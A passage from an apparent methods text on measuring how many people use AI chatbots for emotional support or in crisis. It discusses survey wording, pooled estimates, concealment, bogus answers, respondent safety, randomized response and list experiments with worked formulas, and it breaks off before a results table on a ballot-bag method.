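Changes in a question's tense also affect comparisons over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows the share of adults using chatbots rising from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The 2024 question was "Have you ever used" a chatbot, which includes people who tried one and gave up. The 2026 question was "Do you ever use" one, which is about current habits. With the later wording, the 2024 figure would probably have been lower and the growth larger.

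Asking about a fixed period makes it clearer what the survey measures but introduces memory errors. KFF asked about the past year, and Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, asked which chatbots people had used in the past six months. People forget routine events, such as complaining to a chatbot after work. They also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. Someone who confided in ChatGPT on a terrible night 14 months ago may report it as happening within the past year. A shorter period reduces forgetting but leaves fewer cases to count.

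### Can the surveys be averaged?

From surveys like these, Bodner and colleagues estimated that about 27% of AI users use it for mental health support, or 30% without weighting. A pooled figure weighted by sample size is

pooled share = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

where *n* is each survey's number of respondents and *p* is its result. If every survey measures the same thing without bias, their random errors partly cancel and the average is better than any one of them. The results should then differ by little more than sampling error, which for a survey of about 500 people is at most 4 or 5 points either way. Four of the surveys in the review had between 428 and 507 respondents, and they found 5%, 49%, 53.6% and 88%. They can't all have been measuring the same quantity.

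The surveys also use different denominators. KFF's 16% is a share of all adults, while the Sentio survey's 49% is a share of people with a mental health condition who already use language models. Both figures went into an estimate that the review describes as a share of AI users.

Three of the 18 surveys in the review's main table account for about two-thirds of all respondents, so they would dominate any average weighted by sample size. In the largest, from SurveyMonkey, the 23% used in the calculations is for millennials alone, and the figure for baby boomers was 8%. In the second largest, from the security company Norton, 36% of parents said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. In the third, from the market research company Kantar, 54% had used AI for emotional or well-being purposes.

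The ends of the published range, 3% and 70%, have similar problems. The 3% comes from Anthropic's finding that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", which is a share of conversations rather than people. The review cites Common Sense Media's 2025 companion survey for the 70%, but the review's own table lists that survey at 12%.

The 27% therefore does not estimate how common any particular use is in any particular group, and adding a few more surveys of students could move it by several points. Comparing surveys with similar targets is more useful. Three national surveys of US adults between December 2025 and March 2026 gave fairly close results of 10% (Pew), 15% (the Bipartisan Policy Center) and 16% (KFF). A fourth, from George Mason University, found 53.6% for managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That difference needs to be explained before the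 fourth result is averaged with the others.

### When people hide their use

All these figures depend on people telling the truth. To detect concealment, researchers sometimes also ask respondents about other people, since they may be more candid about their peers than about themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students this way in *Underreporting of AI use* (2024). About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The team also analysed the students' explanations for the gap and concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason surveys underestimate AI use in education.

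If the peer figure were correct and the sample typical, only two in three users would be admitting that they use AI. But a gap like this can appear even when everyone is honest. Suppose 60% of students use AI and all of them say so. Every student could then correctly answer "yes" when asked whether most of their peers use it, and a careless reader would mistake the gap between 60% and 100% for underreporting. Students who use AI openly are also easier to notice than those who don't use it, which raises guesses about how many peers do. Students who sign up for a study may also differ from their classmates.

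People are partly guessing when they report their peers' AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly reported hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. This confirms that students conceal their use, but it also means that these students can't reliably report each other's.

Other studies have found much smaller or reversed gaps. At one selective US college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students believed 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 61.6% of students reported using it at least occasionally. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), about 75% of computing students reported using it for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that at least three-quarters of their peers did. The peer method assumes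 that estimates of peers' use are more accurate than self-reports, which would mean that students in that study exaggerated their own use.

Peer questions are even less suited to sensitive use, because it is less visible to others. Students may notice a classmate using ChatGPT for an essay, but in the November 2025 youth survey only 28% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a friend, so friends' guesses could easily be too low. The stigma also differs, since a student may fear being accused of cheating, while someone in despair may fear pity or a call to the police. Researchers use randomized response and list experiments to try to reduce concealment by hiding each person's answer. They can also link surveys to conversation histories to check answers against what people typed.

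### When respondents invent it

Some respondents give false answers for fun, and others click at random to collect a payment. Along with bots, they can make a rare behaviour look common. Suppose that a share *b* of responses is bogus and that a share *y* of those say "yes". If everyone else is honest, the survey will show

observed share = (1 − *b*) × true share + *b* × *y*

If the true share is 0.5%, and 2% of responses are bogus with half of those saying yes, the survey will show 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.5%. That is three times the true share, and about two-thirds of the yes answers are bogus. The same bogus responses hardly matter for a common behaviour, where a true share of 16% would show up as 16.7%.

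Underreporting does not necessarily cancel this out. If half of the real users in the first example denied their use, the survey would still show about 1.2%, more than double the true rate. A researcher who corrected only for underreporting due to shame would then raise the figure and increase the error.

Standard quality checks catch only some of these people. KFF removed one respondent for meeting at least two of three criteria: failing attention questions, leaving more than 30% of items blank, and finishing in under a quarter of the average time. Pew checked for people who left many questions blank or always chose the first or last option, and removed two. These low numbers suggest that well-run panels have few careless respondents, but someone who reads every question and lies for amusement would pass the checks.

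Contradictory answers can also point to false yeses. In McBain and colleagues' first youth survey, 112 respondents said they had sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous, but three answered "never" when asked how often. They may have ticked the wrong box. Three false yeses make little difference to a figure of 13.1%, but they would matter much more for a behaviour with a true share of 0.5%, which would produce only about five real yeses in the same survey.

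Researchers can also include a trap question, such as whether the respondent uses a chatbot that does not exist. If 1% say yes, subtracting that from the example's 1.5% roughly recovers the true 0.5%. This assumes that bogus respondents say yes equally often to both questions. Even then, with 1,000 respondents, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, almost as large as the estimate. Direct questions can therefore measure emotional support reasonably well, but they are unreliable for anything as rare as suicidal planning in a chat.

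### Looking after respondents

Some people will be in danger while they answer a survey on this subject. Researchers should give every respondent details of crisis services before the sensitive questions and again at the end. If the details appear only after a "yes", anyone glancing at the screen can tell what the respondent answered. The services should also be open when people respond, which for a web survey may be 3 a.m.

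Respondents need a way to decline a question without abandoning the survey. Common Sense Media offered children "prefer not to say" when it asked whether a chatbot had ever shown them something that wasn't OK. 17% said yes and 6% declined, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 23% if the other answers were honest, which is a modest loss of precision. Researchers should also test the questions on people like the respondents. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes interviews the polling company held with young people to evaluate the questionnaire before the national survey.

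Before the survey starts, the team has to decide what it will do if someone discloses an immediate plan to die. A phone interviewer can follow a script and offer to transfer the call. If a web survey collects names, a clinician can call the respondent, but only if someone reads the answers promptly, including those in open text boxes. An anonymous survey can only provide information, and its introduction should say plainly that nobody will respond to individual answers.

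This choice also affects the estimate. Respondents have to know in advance if an answer could lead the team to contact a parent or the emergency services, and some will deny being in danger to avoid that. Suppose ten teenagers in a sample of 1,000 have a current plan and eight of them answer "no" for this reason. The team can help the other two, but its estimate falls from 1% to 0.2%. An anonymous survey might find all ten, but the team couldn't contact any of them. When the main aim is to estimate prevalence, it is usually better to keep the survey anonymous and prominently offer help to everyone who takes it. A school or clinic that intends to act on individual answers should run a screening programme with staff ready to respond, and should not treat the number of disclosures as a measure of prevalence.

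## Randomized response: adding chance to each answer

Randomized response tries to reduce concealment by mixing chance into each answer, so that a "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it. Only the respondent sees the result of the chance event, but the researcher knows the odds and can work back from the whole sample's answers to the prevalence. (Software can add noise to users' data in the same way, as *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) explains.)

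### Warner's design

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner. In a survey of crisis use, the spinner might point to "I have told a chatbot that I wanted to die" with probability *p*, and otherwise to "I have never told a chatbot that I wanted to die". The respondent spins it where the interviewer can't see, then answers only "yes" or "no" to whichever statement comes up.

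Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents have told a chatbot this, *p* is 0.75, and everyone answers truthfully. About 150 of the 200 get the first statement and say yes. About 200 of the other 800 get the opposite statement and also say yes. The interviewer hears about 350 yeses, more than half of them from people who have never done it.

In general, if π is the prevalence and λ is the share of respondents who say yes,

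λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the users who get the statement, and the second is the non-users who get its opposite. Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 20%. If *p* is 1, the design is just a direct question. If *p* is 0.5, users and non-users are equally likely to say yes, so the answers contain no information.

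### The price of privacy

With *p* at 0.75, the estimator divides by 0.5, which doubles any chance error in the share of yeses. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

λ(1 − λ) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²)

On the right-hand side, π(1 − π)/*n* is the variance the estimate would have if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The other term is the variance added by the spinner, which stays the same however rare the behaviour is. When *p* is 0.75, this term is 0.75/*n*.

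When the behaviour is common, randomized response requires a manageable increase in sample size. In Warner's own example, half the population belongs to the group in question, and a standard error of five percentage points takes about 400 people instead of 100. Suppose instead that the true prevalence is 1% and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. A direct question needs 0.0099/0.0025², or about 1,600 people. Warner's design needs 0.7599/0.0025², or about 122,000, because its variance is 77 times as large. With 1,009 respondents, as in the November 2025 youth survey, Warner's design would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and more than a third of such surveys would produce a negative estimate.

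Warner argued that the extra noise is worth accepting when it removes a larger bias. He compared the two methods by mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias. In a sample of 1,000 where 60% belong to the group and a tenth of them deny it, the direct question gives an estimate that is six points too low. With *p* at 0.7, the randomized design's mean squared error is 40% of the direct question's.

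All of Warner's comparisons, however, use true shares of 50% or 60%. Suppose that half of users would deny their use if asked directly, but everyone would answer truthfully with a spinner set at 0.75. The spinner then gives a smaller mean squared error than direct questioning in samples of more than about 80 people if the prevalence is 20%, but only in samples of more than about 30,000 if it is 1%.

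### Three other designs

In the forced-response design, chance sometimes determines the answer. A respondent might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth is, and answer honestly on any other number. If *p*ᵧ and *p*ₙ are the probabilities of a forced yes and a forced no, the prevalence is (λ − *p*ᵧ)/(1 − *p*ᵧ − *p*ₙ).

In the unrelated-question design, some respondents, chosen at random, answer a harmless question instead of the sensitive one. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, asked people to think of an acquaintance's house number. If its first digit was from 1 to 5 (about 78% of the time), they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one about their mother's birthday, such as whether it fell between January and June. If λ is the overall share of yes answers, *u* is the probability of getting the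 harmless question, and *z* is the probability of a yes to it, the prevalence is (λ − *uz*)/(1 − *u*).

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang introduced in 2008, needs no spinner or die. The respondent reads a sensitive statement and a harmless one, such as "My mother was born in October, November or December", then answers either "both or neither are true" or "exactly one is true". Warner's formula still works, with λ as the share answering "both or neither" and *p* as the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) gives an example in which *p* is 0.25 and 65% answer "both or neither". The estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.5 − 1), or 20%.

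The table compares the designs at a true prevalence of 1%. Its last column shows the probability that someone who gives the more incriminating answer is a user.

| Design | Sample for a standard error of 0.25 points | Probability of being a user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1,600 | 100% |
| Warner, *p* = 0.75 | 122,000 | 2.9% |
| Crosswise, *p* = 0.25 | 122,000 | 2.9% |
| Crosswise, *p* = 1/6 | 52,000 | 4.8% |
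| Forced response with a die | 52,000 | 4.8% |
| Unrelated question with house numbers | 28,000 | 7.5% |

Designs that add less noise need fewer respondents, but they also hide each answer less. Even 7.5% is far from an admission, so a researcher who could persuade respondents of this would do best with the unrelated-question design, though it still needs about 17 times as many people as a direct question.

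The designs also differ in how easily people can protect themselves by disobeying the instructions. In the forced-response design, "no" is always the safe answer, and some respondents refuse to say "yes" when their roll requires it. If the true prevalence is 1% and a tenth of those who roll a one say "no" instead, the estimate falls to −1.5%. The main advantage of the crosswise model is that it has no obviously safe answer. But respondents may doubt that a birthday protects them if the survey company already has it on file.

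### Answers given at random

Respondents who misunderstand the instructions, or don't bother to read them, may choose an answer at random. Half of them then say "yes" or "both or neither", which the formula reads as a prevalence of 50%. (This holds for every design in the table.) For the crosswise model, Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, give the resulting bias as

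bias = *r* × (0.5 − π)

where *r* is the share of respondents who answer at random. If *r* is 5% and the true prevalence is 1%, the bias is 0.05 × 0.49, or 2.45 points, and the survey reads about 3.5%. With 122,000 respondents it would still read 3.5%, with a standard error of only about a quarter of a point.

Random clicking distorts answers to direct questions in the same way, but complicated instructions cause more of it. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys were inattentive. With that much inattention, a true rate of 1% would appear as 7% to 16%.

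Researchers can easily mistake this error for success. They usually test an indirect method by asking half a sample directly and the other half indirectly. If the indirect estimate is higher, they conclude that more people told the truth, an assumption known as "more is better". But random answers also raise the estimate of any behaviour that fewer than half of people engage in. *Pouring water into wine* (2019) criticises the evidence for the crosswise model on these grounds, since most earlier tests concerned disapproved behaviour, where greater honesty and random answers both raise the estimate.

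### Tests against known behaviour

Höglinger and Jann avoided the problem by studying people whose honesty they could check. They recruited 6,505 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had each play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In one, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Since one in six should be right by chance, the excess of reported wins showed that about 25% had cheated. In the other, players had to roll a six to win, and the software's record of every roll showed that about 5% had cheated. The survey then asked players whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect designs.

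In the prediction game, the direct question, the unrelated question and forced response all gave cheating rates below 5%. The crosswise model gave about 15%, the closest to the true rate of 25%. In the roll-a-six game, the direct and unrelated questions gave roughly correct rates, forced response gave a slightly negative rate, and the crosswise model gave a rate about eight percentage points too high.

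The crosswise model's better result in the prediction game came partly from false positives. The model identified 28% of the cheaters, compared with 10% for the direct question, but it also wrongly flagged 10.7% of honest players. Because honest players made up three-quarters of the group, they contributed about 8 of the 15 percentage points in the model's cheating estimate, and cheaters contributed about 7. In the roll-a-six game, the false-positive rate was 11.9%. Random answering by 21% to 24% of respondents would be enough to produce these rates, though Höglinger and Jann could not establish the cause and suspected confusion more than carelessness.

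If nobody had told a chatbot they wanted to die, a crosswise survey with the same error rate would still estimate that about 11% of people had. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) demonstrated this kind of failure by asking crosswise questions about things almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. They concluded that the crosswise model, as earlier studies had used it, did not produce more valid data than direct questions.

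Hiding the answer may make some people less truthful. In the roll-a-six game, about 70% of cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and none of the indirect designs did better, though the differences between designs were not statistically clear. Höglinger and Jann suggest that cheaters who realised the website could check their roll felt obliged to confess when asked directly, but used the randomization as cover for a lie.

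Older evidence is more favourable. A 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, summarised by Höglinger and Jann, found that randomized response was more valid than direct questioning on average, though results varied widely. It mostly covered studies from 1965 to 2000 that used face-to-face interviews, in which an interviewer can explain the procedure, or paper questionnaires. It found only six published studies from that period that checked individuals' answers. Sayed and colleagues also cite a later favourable meta-analysis, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*. Neither review rules out the possibility that higher estimates come from respondents' confusion.

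The crosswise model still has defenders. In *Nothing but the truth*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) told some of their 1,946 students to make a good impression when answering about a sensitive traffic behaviour. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. This is good evidence that the format is hard to fake, although such an instruction would also have no effect on people who answer at random.

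A better defence tests the method on behaviour that people are proud of, such as volunteering. If few people volunteer but many claim to, honest answers will lower the estimate while random ones raise it. Sayed and colleagues report that researchers who varied both the desirability and the prevalence of the behaviour found that random answering had no substantial influence, though they could not rule it out. *More than random responding* defends the crosswise model with a similar argument. For a prevalence near 1%, however, even an influence of two or three percentage points would ruin the estimate.

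### Correcting for random answers

One remedy is to explain the procedure in detail and test whether respondents understand it, as in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*. But removing those who fail can introduce a new bias. If people in distress find it harder to concentrate, the check will remove some of the people the survey is meant to count.

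Atsusaka and Stevenson keep everyone and estimate the share of random answers instead. They add an anchor question, a second crosswise question about something that nobody has done, such as bribing someone to get to the top of a transplant waiting list. Any prevalence it shows must come from random answers, so

*r* = 2 × anchor estimate

corrected prevalence = 0.5 − (0.5 − uncorrected estimate) / (1 − *r*)

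Suppose the question about chatbots gives 13% and the anchor gives 12%. Then *r* is 24%, and the corrected prevalence is 0.5 − 0.37/0.76, or 1.3%. An anchor of 11% would double the result to 2.6%. With 1,000 respondents and *p* at 1/6 in both questions, the corrected figure has a standard error of over three percentage points, so the correction removes the bias on average, but the result is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 5%.

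The correction also assumes that respondents pay equal attention to both questions, that neither question affects answers to the other, and that inattentive people choose each option half the time. Researchers can ensure the last by varying the order of the options. Atsusaka and Stevenson's main simulations drew true prevalences between 10% and 45%, and the corrected estimates were right on average. They also attempted to re-examine 49 published crosswise estimates. Many still differed clearly from direct-questioning estimates only if fewer than 20% of respondents had been inattentive.

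Sayed and colleagues use a simpler check. They ask a question whose correct answer the researcher knows for each person. A survey might show a picture of a street and ask, in the same crosswise format, whether it includes a bicycle. Half of those who answer at random will get it wrong, so *r* is twice the error rate. The team calculates that this method measures random answering 3 to 20 times as efficiently as the anchor question.

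They applied a version of the check to four surveys of elite athletes, along with a correction for people who always choose the answer that feels safer. The estimated share of athletes who had used banned substances or methods in the past year fell from 16.6% to 9.8% in one survey and from 37.4% to 30.6% in another. In the first survey, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 22%. The control question asked whether the athletes were licensed, which some of them didn't know, so the team had to estimate how many errors came from ignorance. There is no independent record of doping to show whether the corrected figures are closer to the truth.

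The check can also overcorrect if people take the control question, about a picture of a bicycle, less seriously than the question about doping. In the team's simulations, when 20% of people answered the control question at random but only 5% did so on the sensitive question, the correction turned a true rate of 10% into an estimate of about 2.5%.

### Where the method is worth its cost

Randomized response is most useful for common behaviour that people have strong reasons to deny. Suppose a share *d* of real users would deny their use if asked directly, and a randomized design would make all of them honest but lead a share *r* of respondents to answer at random. The direct question is too low by *d*π, and the randomized one is too high by *r*(0.5 − π). The two errors are the same size when

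π = 0.5*r* / (*d* + *r*)

Below that prevalence, the direct question is more accurate. If half of users would deny their use when asked directly, the threshold is about 5% when 5% of respondents answer at random, 10% when 12% do, and 19% when 30% do. National estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice, at 10% to 19%, fall within or just above this range, so the method offers little clear advantage for the general public. It is more likely to help in groups where such use is more common, such as people with mental health conditions who already use chatbots. Random answers hardly change the estimate when nearly half of a group has the habit.

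Randomized response suits people who have a specific reason to fear whoever is asking and enough time to learn the procedure, such as students answering their university or patients answering their clinic. An interviewer or a well-tested practice question can help them learn it. The method is a poor choice for paid online respondents in a hurry, for 12-year-olds, or for anyone too distressed to follow the instructions. If the main obstacle is embarrassment in front of an interviewer, an anonymous web form is much cheaper.

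*Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 students at a large European university, using randomized response to estimate how many had used AI without permission in exams. With a sample that size and a true rate of 10%, Warner's design with *p* at 0.75 would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question. The study does not estimate crisis use.

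The method has one advantage for measuring crisis use. A teenager who fears that a "yes" will lead to a call to their parents has less reason to lie if no single answer can identify them. Researchers should avoid the forced-response design here, because they would have to tell some people to say they had planned suicide when they had not. Even in a well-run survey, such rare use would be hard to measure accurately. If the true prevalence were 0.15%, OpenAI's weekly figure for explicit suicidal planning or intent, and 5% of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be about 2.6%, more than 17 times the true figure.

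## List experiments: hiding the answer in a total

A list experiment asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher randomly splits a sample into two groups. One group gets a short list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list with one sensitive statement added. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to the average total in both. The difference between the averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

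Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the technique in 1984. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) call it by far the most popular format for sensitive questions among political scientists. Respondents only have to count, while most forms of randomized response require something like dice or a spinner.

### A list about distress

A survey about chatbots might ask, "How many of these were true of you in the past 12 months? Please don't tell us which ones." The short list could be:

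- I talked to a friend or relative about something that was worrying me.
- I slept well on most nights.
- I kept a diary for at least a month.
- I joined a gym or sports club.

The long list would add:

- I turned to an AI chatbot because I felt unable to cope.

Here are invented results for 1,000 people in each group:

| Total reported | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 48 |
| 1 | 280 | 236 |
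| 2 | 410 | 384 |
| 3 | 200 | 242 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | not possible | 10 |
| Average | 1.90 | 2.10 |

The estimated prevalence is 2.10 − 1.90 = 0.20, or 20%. Its standard error is

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀)

where *s*₁² and *s*₀² are the variances of the totals on the long and short lists, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the group sizes. The variances here are 1.07 and 0.91, so the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 29%. If all 2,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 0.9 points.

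### What the subtraction assumes

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The list design assumption is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others. (Researchers call this "no design effects", but in statistics "design effect" also means variance inflation.) The other assumption, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive statement in their total if and only if it is true of them.

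Blair and colleagues' supplementary materials describe several ways in which respondents can break the list design assumption. Some people may compare the statements. After reading about someone who felt unable to cope, a respondent may decide that grumbling to a sister about work doesn't count as talking about a worry. Others may report a total close to zero to show that the sensitive statement doesn't apply to them. If a tenth of the people given the long list above answered zero regardless of the truth, its average would fall to 1.89 and the estimated prevalence would be −1%.

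Researchers can detect large failures of this kind from the distribution of totals. An extra statement can only leave a person's total unchanged or raise it by one, so the long list should not produce more zeros than the short one, except by chance. In the example, the evasive tenth would raise the number of zeros on the long list from 48 to about 143, compared with 60 on the short list. Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai developed a formal test based on this logic. Passing the test does not prove that the assumption holds, because smaller distortions can still produce plausible totals.

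The "no liars" assumption is most likely to fail at the ceiling, when every statement on the long list is true of someone, because reporting a total of five admits the sensitive behaviour. In the table, this applies to ten of the 200 chatbot users, and if they all said four instead, the estimate would fall only to 19%. If the list were badly chosen, so that 40% of people could truthfully agree with every harmless statement, about 40% of users would have to reveal the behaviour or lie. At the floor, a total of zero reveals that the person has not done the sensitive thing, which is harmless here but would matter in a survey about something people are ashamed of not doing, such as voting. Li (2022) shows how to calculate a range for the prevalence that allows for some respondents lying, instead of a single figure that assumes none do.

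Careless answers can push the estimate in either direction. If a share *r* of people give a total without reading the list, then

expected estimate = (1 − *r*) × true prevalence + *r* × *g*

where *g* is how much higher the careless respondents' average is on the long list. People who pick any available number at random will average 2 on the short list (0 to 4) and 2.5 on the long one (0 to 5), so *g* is 0.5. If 10% of people do this, a true prevalence of 1% becomes an estimate of 5.9%. If they say "two" whichever list they see, *g* is zero and the estimate is 0.9%.

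### The cost in respondents

If the two groups are the same size and the totals have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 2/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the whole sample. To estimate a prevalence of 20% with a standard error of two percentage points, a researcher needs about 10,000 people for a list experiment, compared with 400 for a direct question answered honestly. For a prevalence of 1% and a standard error of 0.25 points, the researcher needs about 640,000 people for the list experiment and about 1,600 for the direct question. The variance inflation is therefore 25 in the first case and about 400 in the second.

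The ratio grows because nearly all the noise comes from the harmless statements, and that noise stays the same however rare the sensitive behaviour is. For the 1% case, Warner's spinner needed about 122,000 people, so even that method needs fewer people than a list experiment. In a survey the size of the November 2025 youth survey, with 1,009 respondents, a list experiment would have a standard error of about six points, too large to distinguish 10% from 20% with any confidence.

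Blair and colleagues reached a lower ratio using typical values from past list experiments. In their calculation, the list was about 14 times as variable as a direct question, so a researcher would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 2,000. Their example used a prevalence of 50%, where a direct question is least precise and the comparison is most favorable to the list.

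### Double lists, placebo items and other remedies

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, A and B, with different harmless statements. Half the sample gets the sensitive statement in A, and the other half gets it in B. For each list, the researcher calculates the difference in average totals between the long and short versions, then averages the two differences. *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments* (Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, 2026) used this design in Chile and found that people underreported discomfort with gay employees, co-workers and cashiers by 15 to 23 points.

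Since everyone now provides information about the sensitive statement, the variance falls by about half, as if the sample had doubled. It falls further if the two lists are similar, because the estimate depends on the difference between each person's two totals, so anything that raises both cancels out. Lists A and B should also give about the same prevalence, which provides a check.

Researchers can reduce the noise within a list by choosing statements that are rarely true of the same person. In the example, they could replace the gym statement with "I lay awake worrying at least once a week". Nearly everyone would agree with either that or "I slept well on most nights", but not both, so the pair would add one to nearly everyone's total. Blair and colleagues estimate that good choices of this kind cut the variance by 40% to 55%, but they also reduce privacy. If the harmless statements gave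 everyone the same total of two, then every total of three on the long list would identify a user.

Researchers can also ask everyone directly and use the list only for people who say no. They then add the number who say yes to the estimated number of hidden users, which reduces the variance by 12% to 50% in the applications Blair and colleagues cite. This works only if nobody falsely says yes to the direct question, a risky assumption for rare behaviour.

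None of these remedies makes list experiments practical for measuring rare crises. Even if a double list and well-chosen statements both reduced the required sample as much as possible, estimating a 1% prevalence with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points would still require about 144,000 to 192,000 people.

A placebo item addresses bias instead of noise. The researcher adds a statement that is false for practically everyone, such as "I competed in the Olympic Games", to the short list so that both lists are the same length. People who pick numbers at random then average 2.5 on both lists, so their answers no longer inflate the estimate. In the earlier example with 10% careless respondents, the estimate for a true prevalence of 1% would fall from 5.9% to 0.9%. But an absurd statement may make people take the survey less seriously, and it doesn't correct for people who change their answers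 because the sensitive statement alarms them.

### How much people hide

Accepting this much noise makes sense only if people conceal a lot when asked directly. Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment run up to the end of 2017, published or not. They analysed 264 that also had a direct estimate and a predicted direction of misreporting. Where researchers had expected underreporting, direct questions gave estimates that were on average 3.5 percentage points lower than those from the lists, according to later *Errata*, which correct several figures in the paper's text.

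The corrected thresholds for choosing a list are higher than that average. A list has a smaller typical error than a direct question only if underreporting exceeds 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000, or 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000. Underreporting must reach about 16 points before a study of 1,000 people that compares the two methods has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Underreporting varied widely by topic, averaging about 8 points for vote buying but close to zero for religious prejudice. Most of the topics the team examined in detail were political, so the results are a weak guide to how many people would deny confiding in a chatbot. The team also heard from many researchers who had "not found anything" with a list experiment and never published, which suggests the published results may exaggerate concealment.

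When a behaviour is rare, a list experiment's random error can be larger than the underreporting it is meant to correct. If 1% of people have told a chatbot that they wanted to die, a direct question can underestimate the share by at most one percentage point, even if all of them deny it. A single list experiment would need about 40,000 people before its typical error fell below one point.

### Lists about AI use and suicidal thoughts

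Nguyen and Goto's *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (2024) reports an early list experiment on AI use. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. All the students saw four harmless statements, such as having served on the class management board. One group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT in assignments or tests, and another saw one about intending to do so. The third group saw only the harmless statements, then answered direct questions about whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

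The list experiment's estimate of how many students cheated was almost three times the direct figure. These students had an obvious reason to lie, since their own schools sent the survey and regularly warned them that cheating could lead to expulsion. But each group had only about 460 people, so the standard error would be over six percentage points if the totals had a standard deviation of 1. Careless respondents could also have given higher totals on the longer lists, because the short list had no placebo item. The data come from students in the first months of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how openly people discuss AI use now.

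A larger and more recent experiment found no clear sign of concealment. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site. Of the 504 people they asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The estimate from the other 1,996, who completed double lists, was 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%), so the gap of about three points could easily be due to chance. Respondents had to complete a practice example first, and the Blair–Imai test found no problem. Even with double lists, about ten list respondents provided only as much information as one person asked directly.

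Both figures may be far too low. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it to help with at least one study. About 63% of the survey's respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey sample had used AI to help with a study.

That comparison probably overstates the gap. The donors averaged over 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT, and a single misclassified exchange was enough to count someone as a user. Still, respondents may have forgotten asking ChatGPT for help with one question in a study two years earlier, or may not have thought of that as using AI to complete the study. A list experiment cannot identify use that went unreported for either reason, nor can it count people who never thought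 of confiding in a chatbot as seeking support.

In *Characterizing Misreporters*, Deal (2025) registered a list experiment that comes closer to crisis use. Deal planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific and include statements about having seriously considered suicide in the past year and having received therapy. About half would get the long lists. The others would get the short lists and then answer the sensitive questions directly. Deal also proposed a way to describe the people who conceal something, for example by age or political affiliation. The registration contains no results and does not mention chatbots.

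If the totals have a standard deviation of about 1, each estimate in that trial will have a standard error of four percentage points. At a prevalence of about 6%, as in the 2024 German survey, the 95% confidence interval would run from below zero to about 14%. That is too wide to show whether direct questions miss half the cases or none.

### A secret ballot in a bag

Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a simpler way to hide answers, called the "ballot-bag". They asked 8,385 young people in Egypt who had applied to employment programmes whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Respondents marked their answer privately on an unsigned sheet, folded it and mixed it with other people's in a transparent bag, so neither the interviewer nor the researchers could tell whose it was. Interviewers also asked the question directly and with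 a double list, in separate parts of the same interview.

The table gives the estimated prevalence, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets.

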